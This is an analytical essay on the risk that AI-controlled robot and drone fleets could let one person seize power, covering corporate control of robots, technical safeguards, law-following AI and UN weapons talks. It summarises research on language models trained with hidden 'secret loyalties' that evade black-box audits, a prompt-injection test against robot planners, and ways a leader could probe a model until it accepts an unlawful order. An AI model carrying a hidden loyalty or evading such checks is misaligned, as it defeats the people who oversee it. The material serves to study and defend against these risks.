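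Insiders might still threaten the leader, though. Somebody has to maintain the command software, and the few engineers with full access could become as dangerous as a palace guard. If the machines came from abroad, the manufacturer might also be able to disable them. An autocrat would stop depending on all these people only if the AI could also maintain and check itself.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rely on loyalty, honour and fear, none of which works on software, and "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave many citizens out of work and angry. The paper has a point if advanced AI remains unpredictable, because a ruler could end up replacing unreliable officers with unreliable machines. But a ruler only needs a drone to carry out orders, not to feel loyal, and developers are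 working to make AI follow orders more dependably. A cautious autocrat might keep both soldiers and machines for a long time and use each to watch the other.

An autocrat would face fewer obstacles to building such a force, since no independent court or parliament could block the purchase. The change would be greater in a democracy, where a leader who lost an election might no longer have to give up power. Forethought warns that if either leader succeeded, they could then replace even close allies with AI and might stay in power indefinitely.

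### Could machines refuse more reliably than soldiers?

The third step of the argument assumes that robots obey every order, but developers could train them to refuse unlawful ones. Soldiers may obey such orders because they fear a court martial or the loss of a pension. Robots would not have those fears, and every unit could have the same rule, while a human army's refusal can depend on which regiment is on duty. If the rule worked, a robot force could be safer than the army it replaced. Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and not to take part in coups.

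This uniformity is also a weakness, because a loophole that worked on one robot would work on all of them. A leader with a private copy of the software could try thousands of versions of an order until the copy accepted one. The leader could not test orders on human soldiers this way, because the first few who objected could warn the rest.

It can also be hard to tell whether an order is legal. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each say that the other is breaking the law, and a machine trained to follow the law would still have to choose between them. If it always sided with the court, the judges would gain control of the army, and Forethought warns that they could then stage a coup. Armies have so far avoided the problem by leaving such judgments to human operators, and commanders may be reluctant to buy a weapon that could overrule them during a war.

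## Could a company turn the robots it has made into a force?

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without "at least a strong influence" over it. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, he said this in an answer about the difficulty of bringing to market Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing for factories and homes. He did not suggest arming the robots, and by "army" he probably just meant a very large number. But every Optimus would run Tesla's software, so whoever ran Tesla might keep some power over the robots even after customers had bought them.

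Companies can already switch off many of the machines they have sold. No company could yet turn its machines into a force able to defeat police or soldiers, because civilian humanoids are few and unarmed, and a government could arrest the people sending the orders. A company with a government's help would face far fewer obstacles.

### Musk's stake in Tesla

Musk worried that shareholders might remove him once the robots existed. He held about 13% of Tesla and wanted about 25%, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army*. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted a large say in the company, but "not so much that I can’t be fired if I go insane".

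Two weeks later, shareholders approved a pay package for Musk with 75% of the vote. It pays no salary, only shares, which he earns as Tesla meets targets over ten years. The targets include selling a million robots and raising the company's market value from about $1.5 trillion to more than $8.5 trillion. If Tesla meets them all, Musk will own 28.8% of the voting shares, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package* (2025). The chair of Tesla's board said the package was more about votes than money. New York State's comptroller called it "pay for unchecked power".

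Musk's stake in Tesla has already grown. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored his 2018 pay package, which a lower court had struck down (Dawn, *US court restores Elon Musk’s Tesla pay package*, 2025). Chen's *Delaware Court Reinstates Musk’s 2018 Tesla Pay Deal Valued at $139 Billion* (2025) puts Musk's stake after the ruling at 18.1%, including shares he has the right to buy.

None of these stakes is a majority, but a large minority is often enough to win a vote, because many shareholders don't vote. If shareholders cast 80% of the possible votes, Musk would need about 40% of the other votes to win with 13% of the shares. With 28.8%, he would need only about 22%.

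Electrek objects that anyone who controls an army must be removable. Musk answered that the wrong people held the power to remove him, since many index funds vote as two advisory firms recommend. He has a point that a few advisers could help decide who runs the company. But that is a reason to spread the votes more widely, and a larger stake for Musk would concentrate them further.

### Optimus in late 2026

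Tesla has begun early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, and has installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said it would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027. Tesla's latest quarterly report gave no figures for the robot's output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

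The hands are the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to build. The fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and Tesla still has to make sure the whole robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. The AI also needs work. Tesla's cars collect driving data from millions of trips, but the company has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them just to practise tasks, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

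### How a maker keeps power over machines it has sold

Modern robots, cars and tractors regularly connect to their manufacturer's servers, which gives the manufacturer several kinds of power over them.

Software updates can change what a machine does. In 2017, Tesla used an update to give some cars in Florida extra range so their owners could escape Hurricane Irma. The cars already had the battery capacity, but Tesla's software had locked part of it.

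The manufacturer digitally signs each update with a secret signing key, and the machine installs only software with a valid signature. This keeps criminals out, but it can also prevent the owner from replacing the manufacturer's software. Anyone who controls the key and the update servers can change the software on every connected machine of that type.

Cloud services do part of a robot's work, such as understanding speech or planning a complicated task, on distant computers. If the manufacturer withdraws the service, the robot loses those abilities. Some machines also have a remote lock. In 2022 Russian soldiers stole about $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol. CNN reported that they took some of it to Chechnya and then found that somebody had locked it remotely.

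The best-known military case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX. Ukrainian troops rely on it to communicate and to control drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. According to Reuters, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, drones lost their connections, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has confirmed a separate decision not to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

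If the Reuters account is right, one executive affected a battle by giving an order that a few engineers carried out. SpaceX later used the same power to help Ukraine when, in February 2026, it restricted service there to terminals on an approved list, which cut off many Russian units.

In the Starlink and tractor cases, a company or dealer took away something a machine could already do. Giving robots a new job is much harder. A warehouse robot trained to move boxes can't search a building, and the company would have to train and test that skill before sending it out in an update. Owners can also disconnect a robot from the internet, though they would then lose updates and cloud services. Disconnecting would protect them against new orders, but not against a secret loyalty the manufacturer installed before the sale.

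A manufacturer that can command all its robots at once has to secure that ability, because outsiders can sometimes get the manufacturer's powers. In 2025 security researchers reported flaws that let an attacker take over several Unitree models wirelessly and spread from one robot to others nearby. In early 2026 a hobbyist trying to steer one DJI vacuum cleaner accidentally gained access to about 7,000 of them.

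### Is a civilian robot workforce a latent army?

Musk imagines an Optimus robot for every person on Earth, all running Tesla's software. Some people fear that one software update could turn these robots into an army against their owners. The robots would already be inside homes, factories and offices, and they could open doors and use tools.

Companies have made far too few humanoid robots to turn them into a force today. The research firms Omdia and Counterpoint estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 and 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, respectively. Chinese companies made about 95% of them, according to a Bank of America estimate in a September 2026 Reuters investigation by Eduardo Baptista. Unitree, one of the two largest manufacturers, planned to ship 10,000 to 20,000 in 2026. Many of these robots go to laboratories, schools and shows, and they belong to thousands of owners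 in different countries.

Humanoids are also weak. Unitree's G1 can hold only about 2 kg in each hand, and it runs for about two hours on a battery. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, some humanoids ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, but a flat indoor track is much easier to run on than mud or rubble. Baptista reports that humanoids still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. They would also be vulnerable under fire, because a humanoid is as easy to see as a person and damage to one leg can make it fall over.

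Musk has said that Optimus could work around the clock because it could stay plugged in. That would be useful in a factory, but robots sent to march on a parliament would have to run on their batteries. Owners could stop the robots that were still plugged in by cutting the power.

These limits may not last, and a company could build enough robots soon after they become capable. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it takes 60,000 guards to hold a capital of three million people. Each guard works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so only about 14,000 are on duty at any moment. If robots spent half their time charging, 28,000 could fill those posts. Tesla's Fremont line would make that many in ten days at full speed.

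A company that wanted to use robots it had already sold would need many more of them to have enough in any one city, because they would be spread across the country. If Americans owned a million robots, a city of three million people would have about 9,000. For that city to have 28,000, Americans would need to own about three million, or three years of production at Fremont's planned rate.

The claim that a company could turn the robots it has made into a force is wrong about today's robots, but it could become plausible in the 2030s if humanoids can do police work by then and millions of them accept updates from one company. Robots that build more robots could make this happen sooner. Much would also depend on whether owners could refuse updates and still use their robots.

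### Military interest in humanoids

Armies are studying humanoids, but they are spending little on them. Foundation, a start-up in San Francisco, is unusually open about wanting to build humanoid soldiers. Time magazine reported in March 2026 that the company had research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and had sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials. That $24 million would buy about 1,600 tracked cargo robots at Ukrainian prices. The US Army has also run a competition for military humanoids, with up to $1.25 million available for follow-on contracts.

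China's efforts are broader. Baptista's investigation drew on more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. The armed forces sought to buy a humanoid in May 2025, and in June 2026 they budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data for such robots. Researchers at a military university modelled an attack on an occupied building in which six robots, some of them possibly humanoids, worked alongside troops. The researchers expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years.

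Reuters found no evidence that any operational Chinese unit had an armed humanoid. The state-owned arms maker Norinco advertises its Fuxi humanoid for guard duty and reconnaissance, and an operator can control it remotely. Remote control gets around the weakness of the robot's AI, but the robot then needs a human operator. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) reports that in December 2026 China presented a military humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and other dangerous work.

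Ukraine, which has more experience with ground robots than any other country, has invested in wheeled and tracked ones. It orders them by the thousand, while Foundation's trial involved two humanoids. A tracked robot needs fewer motors than a humanoid, carries more and doesn't fall over when it loses power. Juo-Min Chou, a Taiwanese defence researcher, told Reuters that wheeled, tracked or four-legged robots would generally be cheaper for simple reconnaissance and supply missions. Chou saw more use for humanoids in buildings, tunnels and ships, where stairs and ladders stop most vehicles.

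Those are also the places where a ruler would need robots to make arrests or guard prisoners. Humanoids could therefore matter more for controlling a city than for winning a war, and their poor record at the front is only weak evidence that they would fail as police.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own advanced mobile robots or help others to do so, and to check customers' plans where possible. They did not object to weapons that governments already used for defence and law enforcement.

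The pledge has not kept civilian designs away from armies. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it was a Unitree model, but the company has said it doesn't sell to the military. USCC's *Humanoid Robots* (2024), from a US congressional commission on China, notes that tests of armed robot dogs were already under way. An army can buy a robot from a dealer and add the weapon itself, so a manufacturer's robots can be used in combat even if it keeps its promise.

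Manufacturers could enforce the pledge more strictly by disabling any robot they found carrying a weapon. They would need to monitor their customers and keep a remote switch in every robot, and these powers would also make it easier for a company to misuse its robots. Foundation and Norinco, which openly seek military customers, never signed the pledge, and neither did Tesla.

### Acting without the state

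If the head of a company with millions of capable humanoids decided to use them against the government, the company would have to train them in secret. If that took anything like the 10,000 to 20,000 practice robots that Tesla wants for factory work, many employees would notice. Once the software existed, though, a small team could send it to the robots, whose owners would be charging and repairing them without knowing about the plan. Staff would therefore be a serious obstacle while the company was preparing, but could do little to stop the attack itself.

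Getting weapons would be a bigger problem. Unarmed robots could block doors and frighten people, but they could not hold a building for long against armed police. Arming tens of thousands of them would take a huge purchase of guns and ammunition, which somebody would probably report. A manufacturer of armed drones, such as SkyFall, would find this easier. But it would still need explosives, and its main customer, an army at war, would soon notice if deliveries stopped.

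The state's own forces are the strongest obstacle. The state can find a company's offices, bank accounts and executives. Police could arrest the leaders, and the government could cut power to the data centres and order telecoms companies to block the update servers. Robots that already had their instructions might carry on, but they could not easily get new ones.

Russia's Wagner Group shows how far a private force can get. In June 2023 the mercenary company seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armed column toward Moscow. The army did little to stop it, which shows that a government cannot always count on its own forces. But no large unit joined the mutiny, and Wagner turned back within a day. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash two months later. Wagner had thousands of experienced fighters, but the Russian state had paid for them and supplied much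 of their ammunition.

A company acting alone could more easily threaten to withdraw its robots than order them to attack. If its machines ran a country's ports, warehouses and hospitals, switching them off could do enormous damage. A government could seize the company's offices, but it would still need the signing keys and engineers willing to help restart the machines. The Starlink case suggests that this kind of power already exists on a smaller scale.

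Most of the obstacles disappear if a government consents. The state could supply weapons, give the company legal cover and keep its own troops in their barracks. A president who wanted a loyal force might then need the cooperation of only one chief executive. The risk is greatest in countries that make their own robots, because a government that imports them would also depend on a foreign company and whoever controls it.

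## What technical controls could stop one person from commanding a whole fleet?

Engineers can build machines that ignore an order unless several people approve it. This would stop one person from commanding a fleet only if that person could neither choose the approvers nor replace the machines' software. Most of the technology already exists in nuclear weapons, phones or farm machinery. Armies publish little about whether their drones use it.

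| Control | What it prevents | Main cost in combat | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party authorisation | One person ordering an attack alone | Delay, or failure if approvers are unreachable | Nuclear weapons, in part |
| Signed orders | Forged or altered orders | Lost keys can ground machines | Digital payments |
| Proof of approved software | Secret changes to the software | Slower updates | Phones and servers |
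| Tamper-evident logs | Hidden misuse | Captured logs reveal operations | Website security certificates |
| Limits on place and time | Use outside the approved mission | Navigation errors and false signals | Some landmines and consumer drones |
| Remote shutdown | Misuse that has already begun | An enemy may steal or block the signal | Tractors, satellite terminals |
| Separate commands | One order reaching every machine | Slower coordination | Most armies |
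| Law-following AI | Clearly unlawful orders | Wrong refusals | Office software, no known weapon |

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with local pilots in the cockpits and one young American sentry on guard. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying these locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including weapons held by American forces.

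The change took decades, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the code at American missile silos was once eight zeros, but the Air Force has denied this.

Nuclear crews also work in pairs. The launch switches for the Titan II missile were too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*). The US Department of Defense bars people with access to certain especially sensitive weapons information from the two-person teams. A robot fleet could have a similar rule barring engineers who know a lock's weaknesses from holding its keys.

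These precautions restrain everyone except the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. Other people have to carry out the order, but nobody else has to agree with it. The same system would help protect a drone fleet from thieves and rebellious officers, but it would also give one leader exclusive command of the fleet.

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, reviews proposals to require other officials to approve a president's order for a nuclear attack. One would require the consent of the two officials next in line to the presidency, usually the vice-president and the House speaker. Another would require the attorney general to certify that the order was legal. The main objections are that a country under attack may have only minutes to respond, and that an enemy might disable the system by killing one approver. The succession proposal addresses both by returning sole authority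 to the president if the other two are unreachable. For a robot fleet, though, that exception would give a leader planning a coup a reason to cut off the other approvers' communications.

### Approval by three people out of five

Cryptography can divide a key among several people so that none of them ever holds the whole key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes such a system for digital assets. Any group smaller than the required number learns nothing about the secret, and the required number can rise with the value of the transaction. A fleet could likewise require one approval for a supply run, three for an attack and four for any operation at home. Forethought suggests that military AI require more approvers for larger changes in objectives, and possibly that a court be able to veto unlawful orders.

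Suppose that three of five key-holders must agree, and that each is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Misuse succeeds if at least three are corrupt:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If three of five key-holders must approve an order, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving an unlawful one, the chance that an unlawful order goes through is about 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single key-holder. If each also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable, a lawful order has about a 0.86% chance of failing, because it fails when at least three are unreachable. Requiring more approvals lowers the first risk but raises the second.

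| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that misuse succeeds | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

All this protection depends on the key-holders being independent. If one person appoints five loyal followers, misuse succeeds whenever that person is corrupt, and the risk returns to 10%. Even a 5% chance that somebody has bribed or threatened the whole group raises the total risk to about 5.8%, nearly seven times the risk with independent key-holders. An attack on the communications network could also make all five unreachable at once.

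Different institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and the armed services, should each appoint some of the key-holders. Replacing a key-holder should require at least as many approvals as ordering an attack. Otherwise, a leader could dismiss the key-holders who object and then order the attack.

No group could approve every strike in a large war. Ukraine flies about 12,000 drone missions a day, and if each approval took thirty seconds, every approver would need 100 hours to get through one day's missions. The group could approve whole operations instead, but broader approvals would let the commander do more without asking again.

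### Signed orders and approved software

Commanders could sign their orders with a secret key, as manufacturers do with software updates. A robot would reject an order if anyone had changed even one digit of it.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies the idea to robots that plan their work with a language model. The operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the time window and the level of approval. The language model can propose any plan, but a simple fixed program compares each action with the signed mission and blocks anything outside it. In one example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a sign redirecting all packages to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, but the operator never approved it, and the program does not let text from a camera change a destination.

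In a preliminary test without physical robots, two language models followed planted instructions in 109 of 240 attempts, and the fixed program blocked all 109 resulting actions. The signature proves who approved a mission, but not that the mission is lawful or sensible. It protects a commander from impostors, but it restrains the commander only if the machine also requires other people's signatures.

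Signed orders don't protect a fleet if somebody can replace the program that checks them. Attestation lets a machine prove which software it is running. A protected chip computes and signs a short digital fingerprint of the software, and a remote inspector compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. Forethought recommends taking a fingerprint of every AI model straight after training and storing copies in several safe places to detect later tampering.

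Attestation can't show that the approved version was safe. It also slows repairs. If independent inspectors took two weeks to approve each new version, Ukrainian crews would spend almost a third of every 45-day design cycle waiting. Inspectors could save time by checking only the software that accepts orders and letting developers update the navigation and radio software freely, provided that the two are truly separate.

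### Tamper-evident logs

A good log makes tampering obvious, though no log can prevent it completely. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of matching fingerprints from that point on.

*Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a log to control what each robot may do. A robot whose battery runs low, for example, can move to a less powerful role without the operator's permission once enough other robots have confirmed the change. A move to a more powerful role needs the operator's signature. The operator also limits the total increase, so a robot can't gain dangerous powers through many small steps. Such a limit could also hinder a leader who expands a fleet's duties within the country one arguably lawful order at a time.

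In simulations with up to 100 robots, the checks added at most a few tens of milliseconds to each change, so most of the delay would come from waiting for a person to sign. But one operator's key authorises every increase in power, and the log would only record what that person did, not prevent it. Dividing the key among several people would make the design much more useful against a coup.

Someone outside the chain of command also has to receive the log and be able to act on it. One-way drones destroy their records when they explode, so they would have to transmit the records first, and an enemy might detect the transmission. Sending a sealed copy to a court or parliament after a delay would protect current operations, but a coup could be over before anyone read it.

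### Limits on place and time

A signed mission can expire after an hour or apply only within a marked area. Some landmines already destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, and many consumer drones have had software that blocks flights near airports. Users have removed such limits from their drones, and in 2025 the manufacturer DJI replaced most of its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings.

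Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could fight a domestic rebellion. This would make a fleet much less useful to someone plotting to seize power, though the exception for invaders is a weak point. Ukraine needs this exception because it fights mostly on its own territory, but a dictator could exploit it by calling protesters foreign agents and giving the machines false information to support the claim.

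Geographic limits also depend on accurate positioning. Near the front, a drone may have no GPS, and false satellite signals can make it miscalculate its position. An enemy can easily disable a drone that stops whenever it cannot confirm its position, but if the drone carries on, the limit may fail just when it is needed. Time limits are more dependable because a clock needs no outside signal during a short flight.

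### Remote shutdown

Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that people can operate remotely. The switch should be hard-coded rather than depend on a trained AI model, because a model with a secret loyalty might ignore the command.

Whoever holds the shutdown switch can disarm the country. A plotter with a small loyal force could shut down the rest of the fleet and meet little resistance. An enemy who stole the codes could shut down the whole fleet on the first day of a war, so the control centre would be an attractive target for spies and missile strikes.

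Requiring several people to approve a shutdown helps, but a corrupt group could still misuse the switch. A stop order should be easier to give than an attack order, so a government might require only two of the five key-holders to approve it. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that two or more are corrupt is 8.1%. Giving each part of the fleet its own switch, with different key-holders, would limit the damage that one corrupt group could do.

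The designer must also decide what happens when a machine loses contact. Jamming can block the shutdown of a fleet that keeps working until it receives a stop signal, and it can ground a fleet that works only while it keeps receiving permission. Short flights partly avoid this problem, because a small drone that flies for half an hour can receive permission on the ground as a signed mission that expires on landing. Nobody could recall that drone in flight, but a plotter would need new approvals for the next launch. This works less well for long-range drones that fly for many hours, and for ground robots that may wait in position for days.

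### Separate commands

Forethought suggests dividing control of autonomous weapons among officers, as armies already do with soldiers. A general would then have to go through human subordinates to use a large number of the weapons, and each subordinate could refuse. Coordination would be slower, and neighbouring groups might get in each other's way or attack the same target twice.

Even if a fleet is divided into ten parts, a plotter might need only one. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, told Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a secretly loyal 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The other commanders would need clear authority to defend the government, not just a right to stay out of the fight. But that authority would also make fighting between rival forces more likely.

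Separate commanders also offer little protection if all the machines have the same hidden flaw. Forethought therefore recommends using several manufacturers, with AI from several developers. This makes training and repairs more expensive, and the different systems may work together less well.

### Law-following AI

Law-following AI obeys its user only within the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that the law should require it in high-stakes settings, especially government. Such a system would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal methods to carry out legal ones. The paper calls systems without this restraint "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law may go to prison, but an AI henchman would have little reason to obey the law unless breaking it could get its user into trouble.

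Older proposals relied on programmers to translate a few legal rules into code. Current language models can read the laws themselves. On law school exams, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at most a B in 2022, while the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). AI companies already instruct their systems to follow the law. However, the small chip that guides an FPV drone can recognise vehicles but cannot reason about a constitution, so a fleet's legal check would probably have to be part of the software that turns a commander's orders into missions.

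**Who defines the law?** If the AI relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach conclusions that no court would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many limits on a government's power never come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If a fleet accepted these, the president could declare an order lawful and then give it. One district judge could change the whole fleet's behaviour if it followed rulings from any court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

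A short list of absolute prohibitions would avoid some of these arguments. A rule such as "Do not fire on members of parliament" takes less interpretation than constitutional law. But a short list would leave out many quieter abuses, such as following opposition politicians or closing roads to their supporters.

**How often would the AI be wrong?** Suppose commanders give 10,000 lawful orders and one unlawful order in a month, and the AI wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. It would block about 100 lawful orders, so even if it also caught the unlawful one, about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. Some of those mistakes might get soldiers killed, and commanders would press for a way to override the system. If the AI refused only clearly unlawful orders, it would block fewer lawful ones but carry out more of the doubtful ones.

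**Could someone deceive it?** False information could lead to a wrong legal judgment. A leader could label a peaceful crowd as armed invaders, and an enemy could paint hospital markings on an ammunition truck. Signed information from several independent sources would make such deception harder. But checking those sources takes time, and a drone defending against an incoming missile may have only seconds.

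Developers also have to make the restraint last. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that AI alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience to the law. A government with its own copy of the model could also retrain it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making AI chips that run only certified law-following systems, much as an iPhone restricts which apps its owner can install, but a country that makes its own chips could leave the restriction out.

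### Audits for secret loyalties

Secret loyalties are hard to find because they rarely affect an AI system's behavior, and auditors usually don't know whom the system serves or what would activate the loyalty.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small language models a secret loyalty to test whether auditors could find it. In certain narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. In the three main models, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to activate it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not.

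The audits used five black-box methods, which rely only on a model's answers. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, none of the roughly 3,000 test answers revealed the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditing tool released in 2025, did no better. Even with the name, the best method exposed the loyalty in only 17% of answers, and most of the others detected little or nothing.

An auditor couldn't feasibly test every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstance because there are too many. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 1,000 circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would take 20 million conversations. Military systems would be even harder to test this way, because the trigger might be a place, an image or a radio signal instead of a conversation.

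Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how suspicious samples of the data were. When one-eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven highest-rated examples were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three highest-rated examples was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. These are very small samples, and an attacker might disguise the data more carefully. Inspection also works only if the developer hands over the real data, which a company head with something to hide might not do.

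Examining a model's internal workings is another promising way to find hidden loyalties. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Lamerton and Roger summarise, some methods of this kind uncovered hidden objectives, while questioning the model never did. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work against a loyalty whose creator trained the model to resist them. Lamerton and Roger did not try them on their own models.

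Until audits improve, a fixed program outside the AI model is the better safeguard. It can block an attack that lacks the required signatures, whatever the model's loyalties are. It can't stop the model from choosing the wrong target within an approved mission, so each approval still needs to set narrow limits on the area, time and type of target.

### Jamming and fleets without controls

Remote checks need a communications link, and the war in Ukraine is pushing designers toward drones that can fight without one. Signatures, expiry times and software checks can still work at launch, but recall, live approval and remote shutdown may not work once the drone is in the air. A government could require a working link for patrols at home, where it controls the airwaves, and allow drones to operate without one only at the front, though soldiers could bring those drones back with them.

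All of these controls also depend on whoever builds or modifies the machine. A group that assembles drones from ordinary parts and open software can leave the controls out, and a state that owns the factories can do so on a far larger scale. An inspector who compares the approved fleet with its records could still never learn about an unregistered one. Technical controls can therefore protect a fleet that a government has agreed to restrain, but outsiders need other ways to find machines built without these controls.

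## What laws and agreements limit who may build or command such fleets?

No international treaty limits how many small armed drones a state may own, or how few people may command them. Export rules mainly restrict large, long-range drones, and the United Nations talks concern how much human judgement goes into an attack. National law does more to stop a leader from using a fleet at home, but only while courts and legislatures can enforce it.

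| Measure | Great powers | Small states | Companies | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on autonomous weapons, still under discussion | Only if they agree | Those that join | Through their governments | Hardly |
| Export controls | Weakly, since they make their own drones | Mostly for large drones | Strongly in member countries | Weakly |
| Numerical limits | Only if inspectors could check them | Possibly, between neighbours | No | No |
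| Limits on using the military at home | Where courts are independent | Where courts are independent | Not directly | No |
| Purchasing rules and legislative consent | Mainly democracies | Mainly democracies | As suppliers | No |
| A supplier's refusal | Weakly, if a rival will sell | More, if they import their AI | Only the one that refuses | Not if they use open models |

### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law and regulating the rest, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Any one of the 128 members can block a decision.

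In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text in September 2025, and more than 70 supported doing so a year later.

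The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, commanders should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times, and should be able to deactivate it in time.

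The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Turkey has also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding agreement, according to another United Nations transcript.

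Most governments want to go further. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 152 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 166 did so in 2024. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 voted for the latest one in October 2026. But these resolutions are not binding.

The convention's review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was the best chance so far to start treaty negotiations. Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

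*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty gave up phrase after phrase on the last night. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument", but Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

The experts have until the end of 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide afterward whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross has the better case, since Russia and the United States can use the same veto again in 2028.

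Willing countries could get around the veto by writing a new treaty outside the present convention, as they did for landmines in 1997. The new treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The present convention also doesn't bind Iran, which has never joined.

### What the UN texts leave out

A state could follow every rule in the rolling text and still have ten million drones under one person's command. The text limits how many attacks each weapon may carry out by itself, so an army could comply by restricting each drone to one target and launching a million of them. The text also requires a "responsible chain of command and control", but does not specify how many people must be in it or whether any of them may refuse orders.

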